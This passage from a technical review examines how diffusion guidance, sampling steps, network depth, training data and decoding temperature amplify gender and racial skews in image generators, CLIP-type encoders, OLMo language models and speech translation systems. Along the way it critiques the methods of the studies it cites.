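| Share of women that guidance leaves unchanged | 61% | 63% |
| The same share after a correction to the empty prompt | 52% | 50% |

"Mostly male" and "mostly female" refer to the US workforce. In the surprising third row, an occupation with 55% women at low guidance tends to show fewer women as guidance rises. The formula predicts this for a model that draws women more than half the time without a prompt. When Kim and colleagues altered the empty prompt to make it lean less towards women, the tipping point moved to roughly one half and the asymmetry shrank. They changed only the guidance signal, so this is good evidence that the signal causes much of the asymmetry. This effect may also help explain why an earlier Flux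 model and Stable Diffusion 3 exaggerated male majorities more often than female ones in a study by Girrbach and colleagues.

The empty prompt leans towards women for unknown reasons, though Kim and colleagues suggest that the developers may have rebalanced gender during training. If so, an attempt to reduce bias against women would make the model draw more men in many occupations at normal guidance scales.

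With more than two groups, guidance can increase or reduce the largest group's share. In pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, it increased the largest racial group's share for "author" but reduced it for "singer" and "scientist". For "photographer", the shares of two groups grew. The formula allows all of these results because a group's growth depends on how its share with the prompt compares with its share without one.

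StayFair, Kim and colleagues' correction to the empty prompt, only partly removes the dependence on guidance scale. For FLUX.2, the difference between the highest and lowest share of women across five scales averaged 15.9 percentage points over 33 occupations, and StayFair reduced it to 8.4. The problem also affects models already adjusted for fairness. One version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned to balance gender at a scale of 7.5, still varied by 19.3 points on average between scales of 2.5 and 12.5, which StayFair reduced to 9.4.

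### Samplers, steps and fresh noise

The number of sampling steps can also change the bias. *How I Met Your Bias* tests this on digits where each digit usually has its own background colour, on faces where most young people are women and most old people are men, and on Stable Diffusion 2.1. It measures bias as the share of pictures that follow the planted or stereotypical pattern.

For digits in ten colours, 90% of the training pictures followed the pattern. The share among generated pictures was below 90% with few steps and above it with many. In one set of digit experiments, changing only the number of steps moved the share from 46% to 74%, with little visible change in digit quality. The trend was the same for faces, but the paper gives their training share as 95% in some places and 99.5% in others, so it is hard to tell which of the face results count as amplification.

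When Stable Diffusion was given the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men in its pictures rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. A score for picture quality levelled off early while the share of men kept rising. A developer could use fewer steps without losing much quality, although almost all the pictures would still show men even at the lowest setting. The rise cannot be counted as amplification because there is no training-data baseline to compare it with.

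In the digit models, adding more fresh noise during sampling increased bias, although the researchers had expected it to reduce bias by leading the sampler to rarer pictures. The number of steps affected bias only if the sampler added noise. The added noise had its effect at intermediate noise levels, around the point where the background colour emerges. It made almost no difference earlier, when the colour was not yet determined, or later, when it was already settled.

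Their explanation, that fresh noise moves a half-finished picture onto a different path and most paths lead to the majority, is incomplete. If 90% of the paths lead to red and the noise reassigns every picture to a random path, 90% of the pictures will still be red. Each red picture is less likely to change colour than each non-red one, but there are more red pictures, so the changes in the two directions balance. The red share can rise above 90% only if something else is wrong, such as errors in the network's estimates that favour red and accumulate over repeated jumps.

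The explanation doesn't account for Stable Diffusion either, because the number of steps mattered there even without fresh noise. The researchers also suggest that large steps cause numerical errors, which push pictures away from the learned distribution and towards rarer outcomes. Such errors could affect both kinds of sampler, but they don't explain why step count had no effect on the small models when no noise was added.

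Guidance generally increased bias in these experiments, but the ten-colour digits were an exception at a guidance scale of 13. The colours for digits 0 to 5 are pure ones such as red, and guidance strengthened their link with the digits as expected. The colours for 6 to 9 are mixtures, and they became less common than in the data. Grey, the colour for 9, disappeared entirely. Under the guidance formula, almost every 9 should be grey, because grey makes up 90% of that digit's training pictures but only about 10% of the pictures overall. But the sampler adjusts pixel values rather than colour categories, and it pushed colours away from the average of all the pictures, which is grey. The researchers switched to two colours, red and green, to avoid this problem.

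### Deeper networks

In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained image generators that take no prompt, so guidance cannot explain their results. The networks shrink a picture through a series of encoding blocks into a compact summary and then expand it again. The researchers varied the number of blocks from two to six and trained the networks on celebrity photographs, 58.3% of which showed women.

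| Encoding blocks | Women in generated faces | Change from training data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.7% | +1.4 points |
| 2, with many more parameters | 59.2% | +0.8 |
| 3 | 60.8% | +2.5 |
| 4 | 62.8% | +4.5 |
| 5 | 69.6% | +11.3 |
| 6 | 71.2% | +12.8 |

They found the same pattern in models trained on the handwritten digits 6 and 9, with 6 making up 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the data. The smallest models roughly matched the training shares, and deeper ones drew 9 less often. Unlike guidance, depth did not make the pictures more alike. In the models trained on celebrity pictures, a standard measure of the visual differences between generated pictures rose from 22.9 for the smallest model to 29.1 for the deepest.

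Hakemi and colleagues compare a diffusion model to k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new case by looking at the *k* most similar training examples. They argue that a deeper network forms a more abstract summary of each picture, so it blends more training examples, like a larger *k*. The majority then dominates the blend. If nine people were drawn at random from the celebrity dataset, most of them would be women about 70% of the time, close to the figure for the deepest network. But a diffusion model doesn't take a vote, and similar faces are not drawn at random. Most of the nearest neighbours of a man's face are probably also men, which would weaken the effect.

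The enlarged two-block network had almost as many parameters as the six-block network, yet its output stayed close to the data, so parameter count alone does not produce the shift. This result does not isolate the effect of abstraction, because adding a block to this type of network normally changes several things at once. Each new block usually halves the resolution of the compact summary, lets each unit respond to a larger area of the picture, and adds another connection between the shrinking and expanding halves of the network.

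Incomplete training is another possible cause. Deeper networks can be slower to train, so if every network trained for the same number of steps, the deeper ones might have been further from finished. Hall and colleagues found that classifiers amplified bias most early in training. The table also has only one result for each design. An 11-point shift is far too large to come from chance in sampling the images, but two training runs of the same network could also differ, and a single run cannot show by how much.

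A better test would add layers without reducing the resolution, train each design several times, and measure the shares throughout training. In the same paper, Hakemi and colleagues bypassed the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which holds its most abstract summary, and the pictures for "an actress", "a queen" and "a woman" became almost identical. Another test would count the men and women in pictures made with and without this block, to examine the role of abstraction inside one trained model.

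So far, the evidence shows only that these particular deeper networks generated images of the majority more often. Not all diffusion models that run without prompts show large shifts. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* also used celebrity photographs and found average shifts below one point for binary attributes.

### Why the caption study found so little

Seshadri and colleagues found only 0.68 points of amplification when they used training captions as prompts. This is puzzling if Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally runs at a guidance scale of 7.5, because at that scale the formula would turn a 70% skew into nearly 100%. They may have used that default, but their preprint does not state a guidance scale, a sampler or a number of steps.

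The two results are compatible if most captions already indicate gender. Suppose three quarters of the captions for an occupation describe scenes that show a man 90% of the time, and the rest describe scenes that show a man 10% of the time, so men make up 70% overall. If the population is evenly split, guidance at a scale of 3 pushes the first group to almost 100% men and the second to almost none, which raises the overall share of men only to 75%. The same guidance would raise the share for a bare prompt with the same 70% skew to 93%.

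This argument does not apply to the average of 1.11 points for the bare face prompt after the researchers matched the training captions to it, but that average may hide the effect. With that prompt, women made up less than 5% or more than 95% of version 1.4's images for 16 of the 62 occupations. Only one, dietitian, was that one-sided in the original sample of training images. Part of the difference comes from captions that mention gender, but strong guidance would produce the same pattern. Other occupations moved towards an even split, which lowers the average, or past it, which removed them from the calculation.

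Kim and colleagues' results suggest why the share of women might rise in some occupations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the tipping point is below 50% women, so guidance can increase women's share even in an occupation where they are a minority. This doesn't explain why women were 65% of supervisors in the training images but only 18% in the generated ones.

Rerunning the same prompts and captions with guidance off would show how much of the remaining amplification comes from guidance. Trying a few other scales near the default would be less informative, because Kim and colleagues found that most of the change happens at low scales. Their own tests of Stable Diffusion 1.5 started at a scale of 2.5, so they probably missed much of that change.

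### Auditing across guidance scales

Testing many guidance scales is slow because every picture requires a full run of the generator. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, train a small transformer to predict the outcome instead. They run Stable Diffusion 1.5 and use CLIP to score how masculine the person looks at each of the 50 steps. The transformer learns how this score develops at different guidance scales and can then simulate the scores for a new scale without making any pictures.

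They tested it on three prompts, for a lawyer, a librarian and a scientist, at eight scales that were not in its training data. In 18 of the 24 combinations, its predicted scores differed from the actual scores by no more than chance variation between samples would explain. A prediction took 0.26 seconds on average, compared with 5.04 seconds for generating an actual picture.

That speed-up excludes the computation needed for preparation. For each prompt, the researchers generated pictures from 1,000 random starting points at each of six scales, or 6,000 full runs. Testing six scales directly with 1,000 pictures each would take the same number of runs. The method saves computation only for audits that cover many more scales or need much larger samples, and each new prompt requires new training.

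Rahman and colleagues then audited the model with and without StayFair, allowing the average score to be up to 0.10 away from an even balance at any scale. Both versions failed on the lawyer and librarian prompts, though StayFair reduced the worst gap for the lawyer prompt from about 0.42 to 0.21. Results for the scientist prompt were inconclusive in both versions.

The stated margins of error cover only the randomness in the simulated scores, not the transformer's mistakes. For the scientist prompt, its predictions were off by as much as 0.093 at the highest guidance scale, enough to turn an inconclusive result into a pass or a fail. The verdicts measure distance from an even split, not amplification, but an auditor could use a different reference, such as the share of women in comparable training pictures. The audit would measure how much of the skew comes from guidance if the reference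 were the model's own output at a guidance scale of 1.

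## Architecture and data compared across image-text encoders

Hakemi and colleagues had to train a new network for every depth to test how depth affects an image generator. Researchers who study image-text encoders such as CLIP can start with existing models, because developers have released nearly two hundred with different architectures, sizes and training data. These encoders turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers (vectors), which other systems use to search, label or generate images. Comparisons of released models usually find that data matters more than architecture, but few measure amplification, and most compare models that differ in several ways at once.

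### The contrastive objective

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. In each training step, they process a batch of N pictures with their captions, and the program calculates the cosine similarity between every picture and every caption. This is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For picture *i*, the loss is

−ln [exp(s(*i*, *i*)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(*i*, *j*)/τ)],

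where s(*i*, *j*) is the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, and τ is a temperature learned in training. This is the log loss for a multiple-choice question: which of the N captions belongs to this picture? CLIP averages it with the loss for the reverse question, which picture belongs to each caption. Training therefore pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart.

Nobody labels gender, but the encoders can lower the loss by using it. With enough data and capacity, the similarity divided by τ would equal, up to a constant,

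ln [P(picture, caption) / (P(picture) × P(caption))],

which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Suppose 70% of pictures captioned "programmer" show men, half of all pictures do, and the pictures differ in no other way. The ideal score is then ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for pictures of men and ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for pictures of women. If men made up 70% of all pictures, both scores would be zero. An ideal encoder thus copies the association between "programmer" and men, not the 70% share.

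Researchers often read such associations from the vectors with an embedding association test. To test whether a model links flowers with pleasantness more than insects, they take each flower or insect *w* and calculate

s(*w*) = average similarity to pleasant items − average similarity to unpleasant items.

The effect size *d* is the average s for flowers minus the average for insects, divided by the standard deviation of s over both sets. If the averages are 0.03 and −0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.025, *d* is 1.6. With sets of equal size, *d* can't exceed 2. Because of the division, a tiny but consistent difference can produce as high a *d* as a large one.

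### A regression on 131 models

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 of these tests on 131 CLIP-type models. The models covered 55 architectures, had 102 million to 5 billion parameters, and were trained on 26 datasets of 12 million to 5 billion image-text pairs. The tests measured how strongly the models linked pleasantness with flowers or insects, musical instruments or weapons, and groups of people defined by race, gender or age.

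The researchers fitted a mixed-effects regression to the resulting 3,406 scores:

*d* = intercept + architecture family + dataset family + b₁ log(parameters) + b₂ log(dataset size) + adjustments for the type of test + error.

The adjustments let the intercept and both slopes vary between types of test. The baseline dataset was CC12M, a set of 12 million pairs in which the developers had replaced people's names with a placeholder. Compared with models trained on CC12M, those trained on DFN, whose developers used a neural network to select well-matched pairs, scored 0.61 higher, and those trained on seven other dataset families scored 0.31 to 0.40 higher. No architecture family had a significant effect at the paper's threshold of p < 0.01. The coefficients were 0.06 for vision transformers and 0.07 for each of two types of convolutional network.

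These coefficients do not show what share of the variation each factor explains, and the paper does not report it. But its variance estimates show that the type of test mattered a great deal, with a variance of 0.46 between types and 0.20 left unexplained.

Most of the dataset effect comes from the difference between CC12M and the other datasets, since the seven middle families differ from one another by less than 0.1. CC12M was also the smallest dataset, so models trained on it may have weaker associations simply because they learned less. Models that performed better on standard image tasks tended to show a stronger preference for flowers over insects (a correlation of 0.56) and for instruments over weapons (0.78). The regression adjusts for dataset size, but only with a linear term in the logarithm of size.

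The evidence that architecture doesn't matter is also limited. Only 17 of the models had convolutional image encoders, and the 95% interval for one of the two types, ResNets, ran from −0.07 to 0.22. The regression has no term for the individual model, so it treats the 26 scores from each model as independent, which probably makes its estimates look too precise.

Ghate and colleagues conclude that bias amplification often originates in data curation, but they did not measure the associations in the training sets. A filter that keeps the more stereotyped image-text pairs makes the training data more biased, but a model that only reproduces the bias in those data has not amplified it.

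### Co-occurrence in the training pictures

Girrbach and colleagues supplied the missing measurement for LAION-400M by calculating the share of women in the pictures captioned with each word. They used this share to predict gender associations in CLIP models trained on the same collection, and also compared it with Stable Diffusion's output. To measure the associations in CLIP, they took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", and calculated how much closer each word's vector was to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

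A straight-line fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on which photographs represented women and men. The fit was best with photographs from LAION itself. The model and its training data were the same each time, so some of the unexplained variation comes from the choice of test pictures. A curved fit explained only one to three percentage points more. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models, though the fit was weaker for a second word list with more general terms.

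Most of the differences between words therefore follow from simple co-occurrence but, as with Stable Diffusion, a close fit does not rule out amplification. Even the slope would not reveal amplification here, because CLIP's associations are standardised differences in similarity, so no particular slope corresponds to exact copying. A researcher could instead use the ideal score above to calculate how large each difference should be, then compare that with the difference in the model.

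### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and combines the features they detect over many layers. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and can combine information from all of them from the first layer. Mondal and Jagtap write that the transformer's architecture itself amplifies visual bias, perhaps because it picks up more background cues, and they cite an effect 54% larger than in convolutional networks.

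The figure comes from Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), in *Biased Attention*. They fine-tuned four networks of each type, all pretrained on ImageNet, on web pictures of chief executives, engineers, nurses and schoolteachers. One training set had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. In the other, 90% of the chief executives and engineers were men and 90% of the nurses and teachers were women. Each set had 3,600 pictures, and they repeated every training run five times. They measured the difference in accuracy between the two versions of each network on a gender-balanced test.

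The difference averaged 0.17 for transformers and 0.11 for convolutional networks. The paper also gives the difference as a percentage of the accuracy after balanced training, so readers can estimate the networks' accuracy.

| Network | Type | Loss of accuracy from skewed data | Accuracy after balanced training | Accuracy after skewed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | Convolutional | 6 points | 60% | 54% |
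| VGG16 | Convolutional | 10 | 54% | 44% |
| Inception | Convolutional | 10 | 67% | 57% |
| ResNet152 | Convolutional | 18 | 74% | 56% |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 13 | 42% | 29% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 17 | 43% | 26% |
| ViT-B/32 | Transformer | 18 | 46% | 28% |
| ViT-L/32 | Transformer | 20 | 48% | 28% |

The transformers did poorly even with balanced data, and after skewed training they were barely better than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy alone cannot show whether they relied entirely on gender or had learned very little, because a network that labelled every man a chief executive or engineer, and every woman a nurse or teacher, would also be right about 25% of the time.

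Mandal and colleagues fine-tuned both types on the same images, but they retrained only the last two blocks of the convolutional networks and every layer of the transformers, with different early-stopping rules. They also did not match the networks for size. ResNet152 lost as much accuracy as ViT-B/32, so the difference between the averages depends heavily on which four networks represent each type.

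The association test also gave mixed results. With faces visible, the transformers had stronger gender associations than the convolutional networks. With faces blacked out, the convolutional networks had stronger associations than the transformers after balanced training (0.79 compared with 0.44). The convolutional networks' associations were also stronger after balanced training than after skewed training. The test used only a few pictures per occupation and did not adjust for how widely each network spreads its vectors.

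A comparison of four of OpenAI's CLIP models is more relevant to pretraining. Mandal and colleagues asked the models to match pictures of men and women to 100 occupations. For women, the three most common occupations made up 59% of the answers with transformer encoders and 52.5% with convolutional ones. For men, the figures were 48% and 46.5%. These percentages measure how concentrated the answers were, not how stereotyped. For example, one transformer's three most common answers for men included "hairdresser". None of these results shows that vision transformers amplify bias more than convolutional networks with the same size and training.

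### Changing one factor at a time

The largest comparison so far shows that a correlation across released models can be misleading. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models with up to 3.6 billion parameters on two tasks. One was recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men are rare. The other, UrbanCars, used images made by pasting a city or country car onto an urban or rural background, with an extra object such as a traffic light or a cow. The study recorded worst-group accuracy, which measures reliance on misleading clues, not amplification.

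They then looked for sets of models that differed only in the size of the vision transformer, with the same model family, training data, image resolution and patch size.

| Measure | Correlation with size across all models | Average change when only size increased |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy on ImageNet | +0.68 | +2.6 points |
| Worst-group accuracy, blond hair | +0.48 | −0.6 points |
| Worst-group accuracy, UrbanCars | +0.05 | −4.2 points |

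Larger models tended to do better on blond hair, yet making a model larger slightly reduced its accuracy on average. This is probably because developers often give larger models more or better data, so the correlation between size and accuracy reflects the benefits of the data. A regression can adjust for such differences only if it includes them and they vary separately across the released models. If every model with a given architecture also has the same training data, no statistical method can separate the effects of architecture and data.

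Matching models helps, but it provides weaker evidence than retraining them. The 26 comparisons come from only 29 models and overlap, because a set of four sizes provides six pairs. Each model also comes from a single training run. In one set trained on LAION data, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% from the smallest model to the largest, and some of that variation may be chance. Researchers who retrain models can repeat each run and either fix unrecorded choices, such as the learning rate and the order of the data, or vary them at random.

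Sarridis and colleagues also found that increasing the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average but raised it by 1.6 on the blond-hair task, so the same architectural change can help or hurt depending on the bias. Neither convolutional nor transformer encoders were consistently better. On both tasks, the main family of transformer-based CLIP models had a lower average than one convolutional family (ConvNeXt) and a higher average than another (ResNet).

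Conclusions about data also depend on the measure of bias. In the regression by Ghate and colleagues, DFN data was the most strongly associated with bias, but models trained on its largest version had the highest average worst-group accuracy in classifying blond hair. A model that recognises concepts well may both link them more strongly with pleasantness and be less easily misled by a person's gender.

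### More data or different data

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open version trained on LAION with the same loss. They measured how often the models matched portraits to crime-related captions, and defined skew as the relative gap between groups, so that rates of 12% and 8% give 0.5. The larger encoder had a smaller gender skew than the smaller one when trained on OpenAI's data (0.23 compared with 1.19), but a larger skew when trained on 400 million LAION pairs (2.18 compared with 0.45). The effect of size thus seems to depend on the data, although separate teams trained the two families and may also have used different training recipes.

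Relative gaps can exaggerate differences when the rates are low. OpenAI's larger model assigned crime captions to 13% of the portraits, and its skew of 0.23 implies rates of about 12% and 14% for the two genders. The larger OpenCLIP model trained on 2 billion pairs assigned them to 3%, and its skew of 2.65 implies rates of about 1% and 5%. The absolute gap between genders is about three percentage points in both models.

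The same study found that expanding LAION from 400 million to 2 billion pairs increased this skew for both encoder sizes on one set of portraits. On a second set, the larger encoder's skew fell from 3.10 to 1.24. Earlier work had suggested that larger datasets worsen bias. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found more hateful content in the captions of the larger LAION collection. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examined 43 CLIP models and found that only those trained on the largest dataset had learned human-like impressions of traits such as trustworthiness from faces. But larger collections may also differ in content, and these comparisons do not separate the effect of content from that of size.

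Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of dataset size in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs and drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion, so all three sets had the same expected mix of content. Each model trained on 100 billion examples, which took 100 passes through the smallest set and one through the largest. More data did not change the models' overall lean towards one gender (representation bias) or their links between gender and occupation (association bias), but it did reduce differences in accuracy between income groups and regions. The results do not cover datasets of between 12 million and 1 billion pairs.

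Changing the content of the training data does affect bias. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on data rebalanced to reduce representation and association bias. Fine-tuning on balanced data worked well against representation bias but less well against association bias.

### A different contrastive loss

SigLIP, a family of encoders from Google, replaces CLIP's multiple-choice question with a separate yes-or-no question about whether each picture and caption belong together. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026) suggests that this could give better-calibrated scores for rare kinds of art, because a caption's score no longer depends on the other captions in the comparison. The paper leaves testing this to future work.

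In theory, replacing CLIP's loss with the yes-or-no loss should not change the associations a model learns. If the non-matching pairs are random combinations of pictures and captions, the ideal score under both losses is the same logarithm, up to a constant. Any difference in bias would have to come from limited capacity, limited data or incomplete training.

Comparing the released models can't settle whether such a difference exists. In the tests by Sarridis and colleagues, SigLIP models averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy on blond hair, compared with 71.0% for the main CLIP family. But SigLIP was also trained on a different dataset, WebLI, which has 10 billion pairs. A proper test would train the same encoders on the same pairs with each loss.

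Its successor kept the yes-or-no loss but used data that the developers had adjusted to reduce bias. According to *SigLIP 2* (2025), representation bias fell from 35.6 to 19.4 in a smaller encoder and from 35.5 to 7.3 in a larger one. The developers also changed other parts of the training, so the data may not account for the whole reduction. Encoder size made almost no difference in the original models, but in the new ones the larger encoder had less than half the bias of the smaller.

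## Language models compared with the text they learned from

The Allen Institute for AI released the language model OLMo 7B together with its training corpus, Dolma, which contains about three trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Outsiders can therefore count how often the training text shows women as engineers or men as nurses. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the gender balance of 220 occupations in Dolma with the balance in the model's own writing. By their main score, the model's output was clearly more skewed than the corpus, but they counted gender differently in the corpus and in the output.

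### Counts from Dolma and from OLMo

For each occupation, Thaler and colleagues sampled 100,000 Dolma documents that mention it, split them into sentences, and looked for sentences containing both the occupation and a gendered word, such as "she", "him" or "nephew". Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

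They then gave OLMo 7B the beginnings of 23 sentences to complete, none of which mentioned gender. Thirteen were neutral about the worker ("The [occupation] enjoys"), five were flattering and five were unflattering. The researchers used four decoding settings and generated 50 texts for every combination of occupation, prompt and setting. They did the same with two later versions of the model, OLMo 7B SFT and OLMo 7B Instruct, for a total of over 3 million texts. The developers had fine-tuned the SFT version on example requests and good answers (instruction tuning), and had trained the Instruct version further on pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning).

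The main score is how far an occupation's gender split is from even, averaged over occupations. An occupation with 20% or 80% women scores 0.30.

| | Dolma | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from an even split | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Average change in women's share since Dolma | – | −8.5 points | +10.5 points | +27.1 points |

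The preference-tuned model is as far from an even gender split as Dolma is, but it over-represents women in most occupations. In architecture and engineering, the scores imply that women's share was about 19% in Dolma, 12% in the base model and 70% after preference tuning. In construction, the implied share rose only from about 13% in Dolma to about 25% after preference tuning, so the ranking of occupations by women's share was partly preserved.

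Thaler and colleagues suggest that the tuning data explain the rise. In the instruction data, 61% of the gendered associations were male, a smaller male skew than Dolma's. In the preference data, the better answers had a smaller gender imbalance (12.8%) than the worse ones (20.4%). But both datasets lean male, so imitation alone cannot explain why the final model writes mostly about women.

### How much of the increase comes from the counting

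The corpus counts include people who don't have the job. "She called the plumber" adds a woman to the count for plumbers. Suppose that 90% of the plumbers in a corpus are men, that half the gendered words in sentences about plumbers refer to someone else, and that 60% of those refer to men. The count then gives 75% men. A prompt such as "The plumber enjoys" makes the plumber the subject, so a model that has learned the correct figure might write about men 90% of the time and appear to have amplified the bias by 15 percentage points. The corpus sentences differ from the prompts, as Stable Diffusion's captions differ from its prompts.

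Discarding texts can also create a skew. Thaler and colleagues kept a generated text only if all its gendered words belonged to one gender. Suppose 70% of the people a model writes about are men, and each text mentions two people whose genders are independent. Both are men in 49% of texts and both are women in 9%, and the rule discards the other 42%. Men then make up 84% of the people in the remaining texts. This example is extreme because most of the gendered words in a short text probably refer to one person. If only half the texts mention a second person, men's share rises from 70% to about 75%. Women's share fell by an average of 8.5 points in the base model, so a rule like this could account for a good part of the fall.

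The measure in the second row of the table has a different problem, which is that it tracks only women's share. Thaler and colleagues call a positive value amplification and a negative one de-amplification, but a rise in women's share is positive both among nurses, where it increases the skew, and among engineers, where it reduces it. The base model's average of −8.5 means that women's share fell, which worsens the imbalance only because most occupations in Dolma lean male.

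The sector figures suggest that the base model shifted towards men in general rather than exaggerating each occupation's own lean. Women's share fell in 21 of the 22 sectors and rose only in cleaning, by 2.7 points. In personal care, the scores imply that it fell from about 58% in Dolma to about 52% in the model, which is closer to an even split. These averages can hide imbalances in single occupations, though. Dolma's cleaning sector has a distance of only 0.02, even though it includes homemakers, who are 84.8% women.

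The distance score fell from 0.35 to 0.21 after instruction tuning, but this change is also hard to interpret because the prompts changed along with the model. The base model completed sentences, while the tuned models answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]". Asking for a profile of one person may explain some of the fall.

Researchers could test the base model more fairly by cutting off real sentences from Dolma after the occupation and letting the model continue them. They could then use the same method to label the worker's gender in the original sentences and in the continuations.

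Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, repeated part of the study with a newer model, OLMo 3. They generated stories about workers in 15 occupations and used another language model to label each worker's gender, which avoids discarding stories that mention both men and women. The labels were right for 90.5% of stories where the prompt had stated the gender. The base model already wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations on an initial list. The odds that a worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high as in the base model after instruction tuning, 2.8 times after preference tuning, and 3.1 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. An odds ratio of 3.1 would raise the share of women from 50% to 76%.

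Here too, the base model had different prompts from the tuned versions. The tuned versions shared a prompt, so comparisons among them are cleaner, but the margins of error around the three ratios overlap heavily. In the instruction-tuning data, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones overall, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men, so these data do not explain the rise. Because Gadhia and colleagues did not count genders in the pretraining corpus, nobody can tell from their results whether OLMo 3's base model amplified the bias in its data.

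### Temperature and other decoding settings

Thaler and colleagues report that their results hold regardless of the decoding setting. In a regression for each model, decoding setting and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. This is surprising because one setting was a temperature of 0.7, which should favour the majority.

At a temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales. If the only options are "he" and "she", then

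odds of "he" at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T).

With a 70% probability of "he", the odds are 2.33. At a temperature of 0.7 they become 3.36, which is a probability of 77%.

| "He" at temperature 1 | At 0.7 | At 0.5 | Always the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 69% | 100% |
| 70% | 77% | 84% | 100% |
| 80% | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

The other settings should matter less. One was plain sampling at a temperature of 1. Another was top-k sampling, which kept only the 40 most likely words at each step. These will usually include both "he" and "she", so the ratio between them stays the same. Top-p sampling kept the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, so it removes "she" only if more likely words already reach that total.

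The regression could therefore have missed a real effect of temperature. Suppose women's share varies across occupations and prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a temperature of 0.7 lowers it by 8 points everywhere, about the largest shift in the table. Only a quarter of the texts use that setting, so it would add a variance of 8² × ¼ × ¾ = 12 to the 400 from everything else, or 2.9% of the total. The regression shows that decoding matters much less than the choice of occupation, but it is consistent with the full shift that the one-word calculation predicts.

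Longer texts may also weaken the shift, because a text can establish a character's gender before the first pronoun. Once the model has written "Maria", the next pronoun is almost certain at any temperature. When a name determines the gender, lowering the temperature makes the most likely names even more likely, and those names may not belong to the more likely gender. For example, if a model gives 70 men's names a probability of 1% each and three women's names 10% each, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 reduces the men's share from 70% to about 47%.

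Tests on newer models give mixed results. In *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B made 78.6% of its protagonists women at a temperature of 1 and 81.7% when it always took the most likely word. If every story had depended on a single choice with a 78.6% probability of a woman, the second figure would have been 100%. The small change makes sense if the model almost always writes about women for most occupations and almost always about men for the rest, since the share of women in an already one-sided occupation can't change much.

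Gadhia and colleagues found a larger effect in OLMo 3. Their estimates imply that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 multiplied the odds of a woman by about 2.6, which would be enough to raise the share of women from 50% to 72%. Lowering the temperature can therefore also strengthen the lean of a model that already favors women.

Older studies differ even on whether sampling raises or lowers measured bias. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) warns that decoding settings can change a study's conclusions dramatically. With GPT-2, always taking the most likely word gave much higher bias ratios than sampling did, although it produced only one text per prompt. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) found relatively low bias with beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once, nearly as little when the model always took the most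 likely word, and more with sampling. That comparison used different measures, including how often gendered words appear with other words, so the results need not conflict.

### Speech translation

OLMo's general shift towards men has a parallel in speech translation. The words "I have become a student" don't reveal the speaker's gender in English, but an Italian translation has to use either "diventato" (masculine) or "diventata" (feminine) for "become". In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied how translation systems make this choice in Spanish, French and Italian. They picked systems trained on a single open dataset so that they could count both forms of each word in the training data. On average, 68% to 72% of the occurrences were masculine.

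One of the systems was a transformer that translates into several languages. When it used a feminine form in Spanish, that form was the rarer one in the training data 88% of the time. Conti and colleagues conclude that the system does not simply copy the gender counts for each word. The 88% alone is weak evidence for this, because the test recordings come from real speakers with a known gender, and a system that recognises a woman's voice should use the feminine form however rare it is.

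A comparison with the masculine choices is more convincing. In the training data, the masculine form was more common for 88% of the words that the system made feminine and for 91% of those it made masculine, so whether the data favoured the masculine for a particular word hardly affected the choice.

The researchers replaced the audio encoder's output with zeros to find out what the systems predict without the speaker's audio. The decoder, which writes the translation, could then use only the preceding translated words. Researchers call the decoder used this way the internal language model. The table compares the average probability this model assigns to the masculine form with the masculine share in the training data. The Conformers are separate systems for each language and use a different type of audio encoder.

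| | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer: training data | 68% | 71% | 68% |
| Transformer: internal language model | 76% | 81% | 73% |
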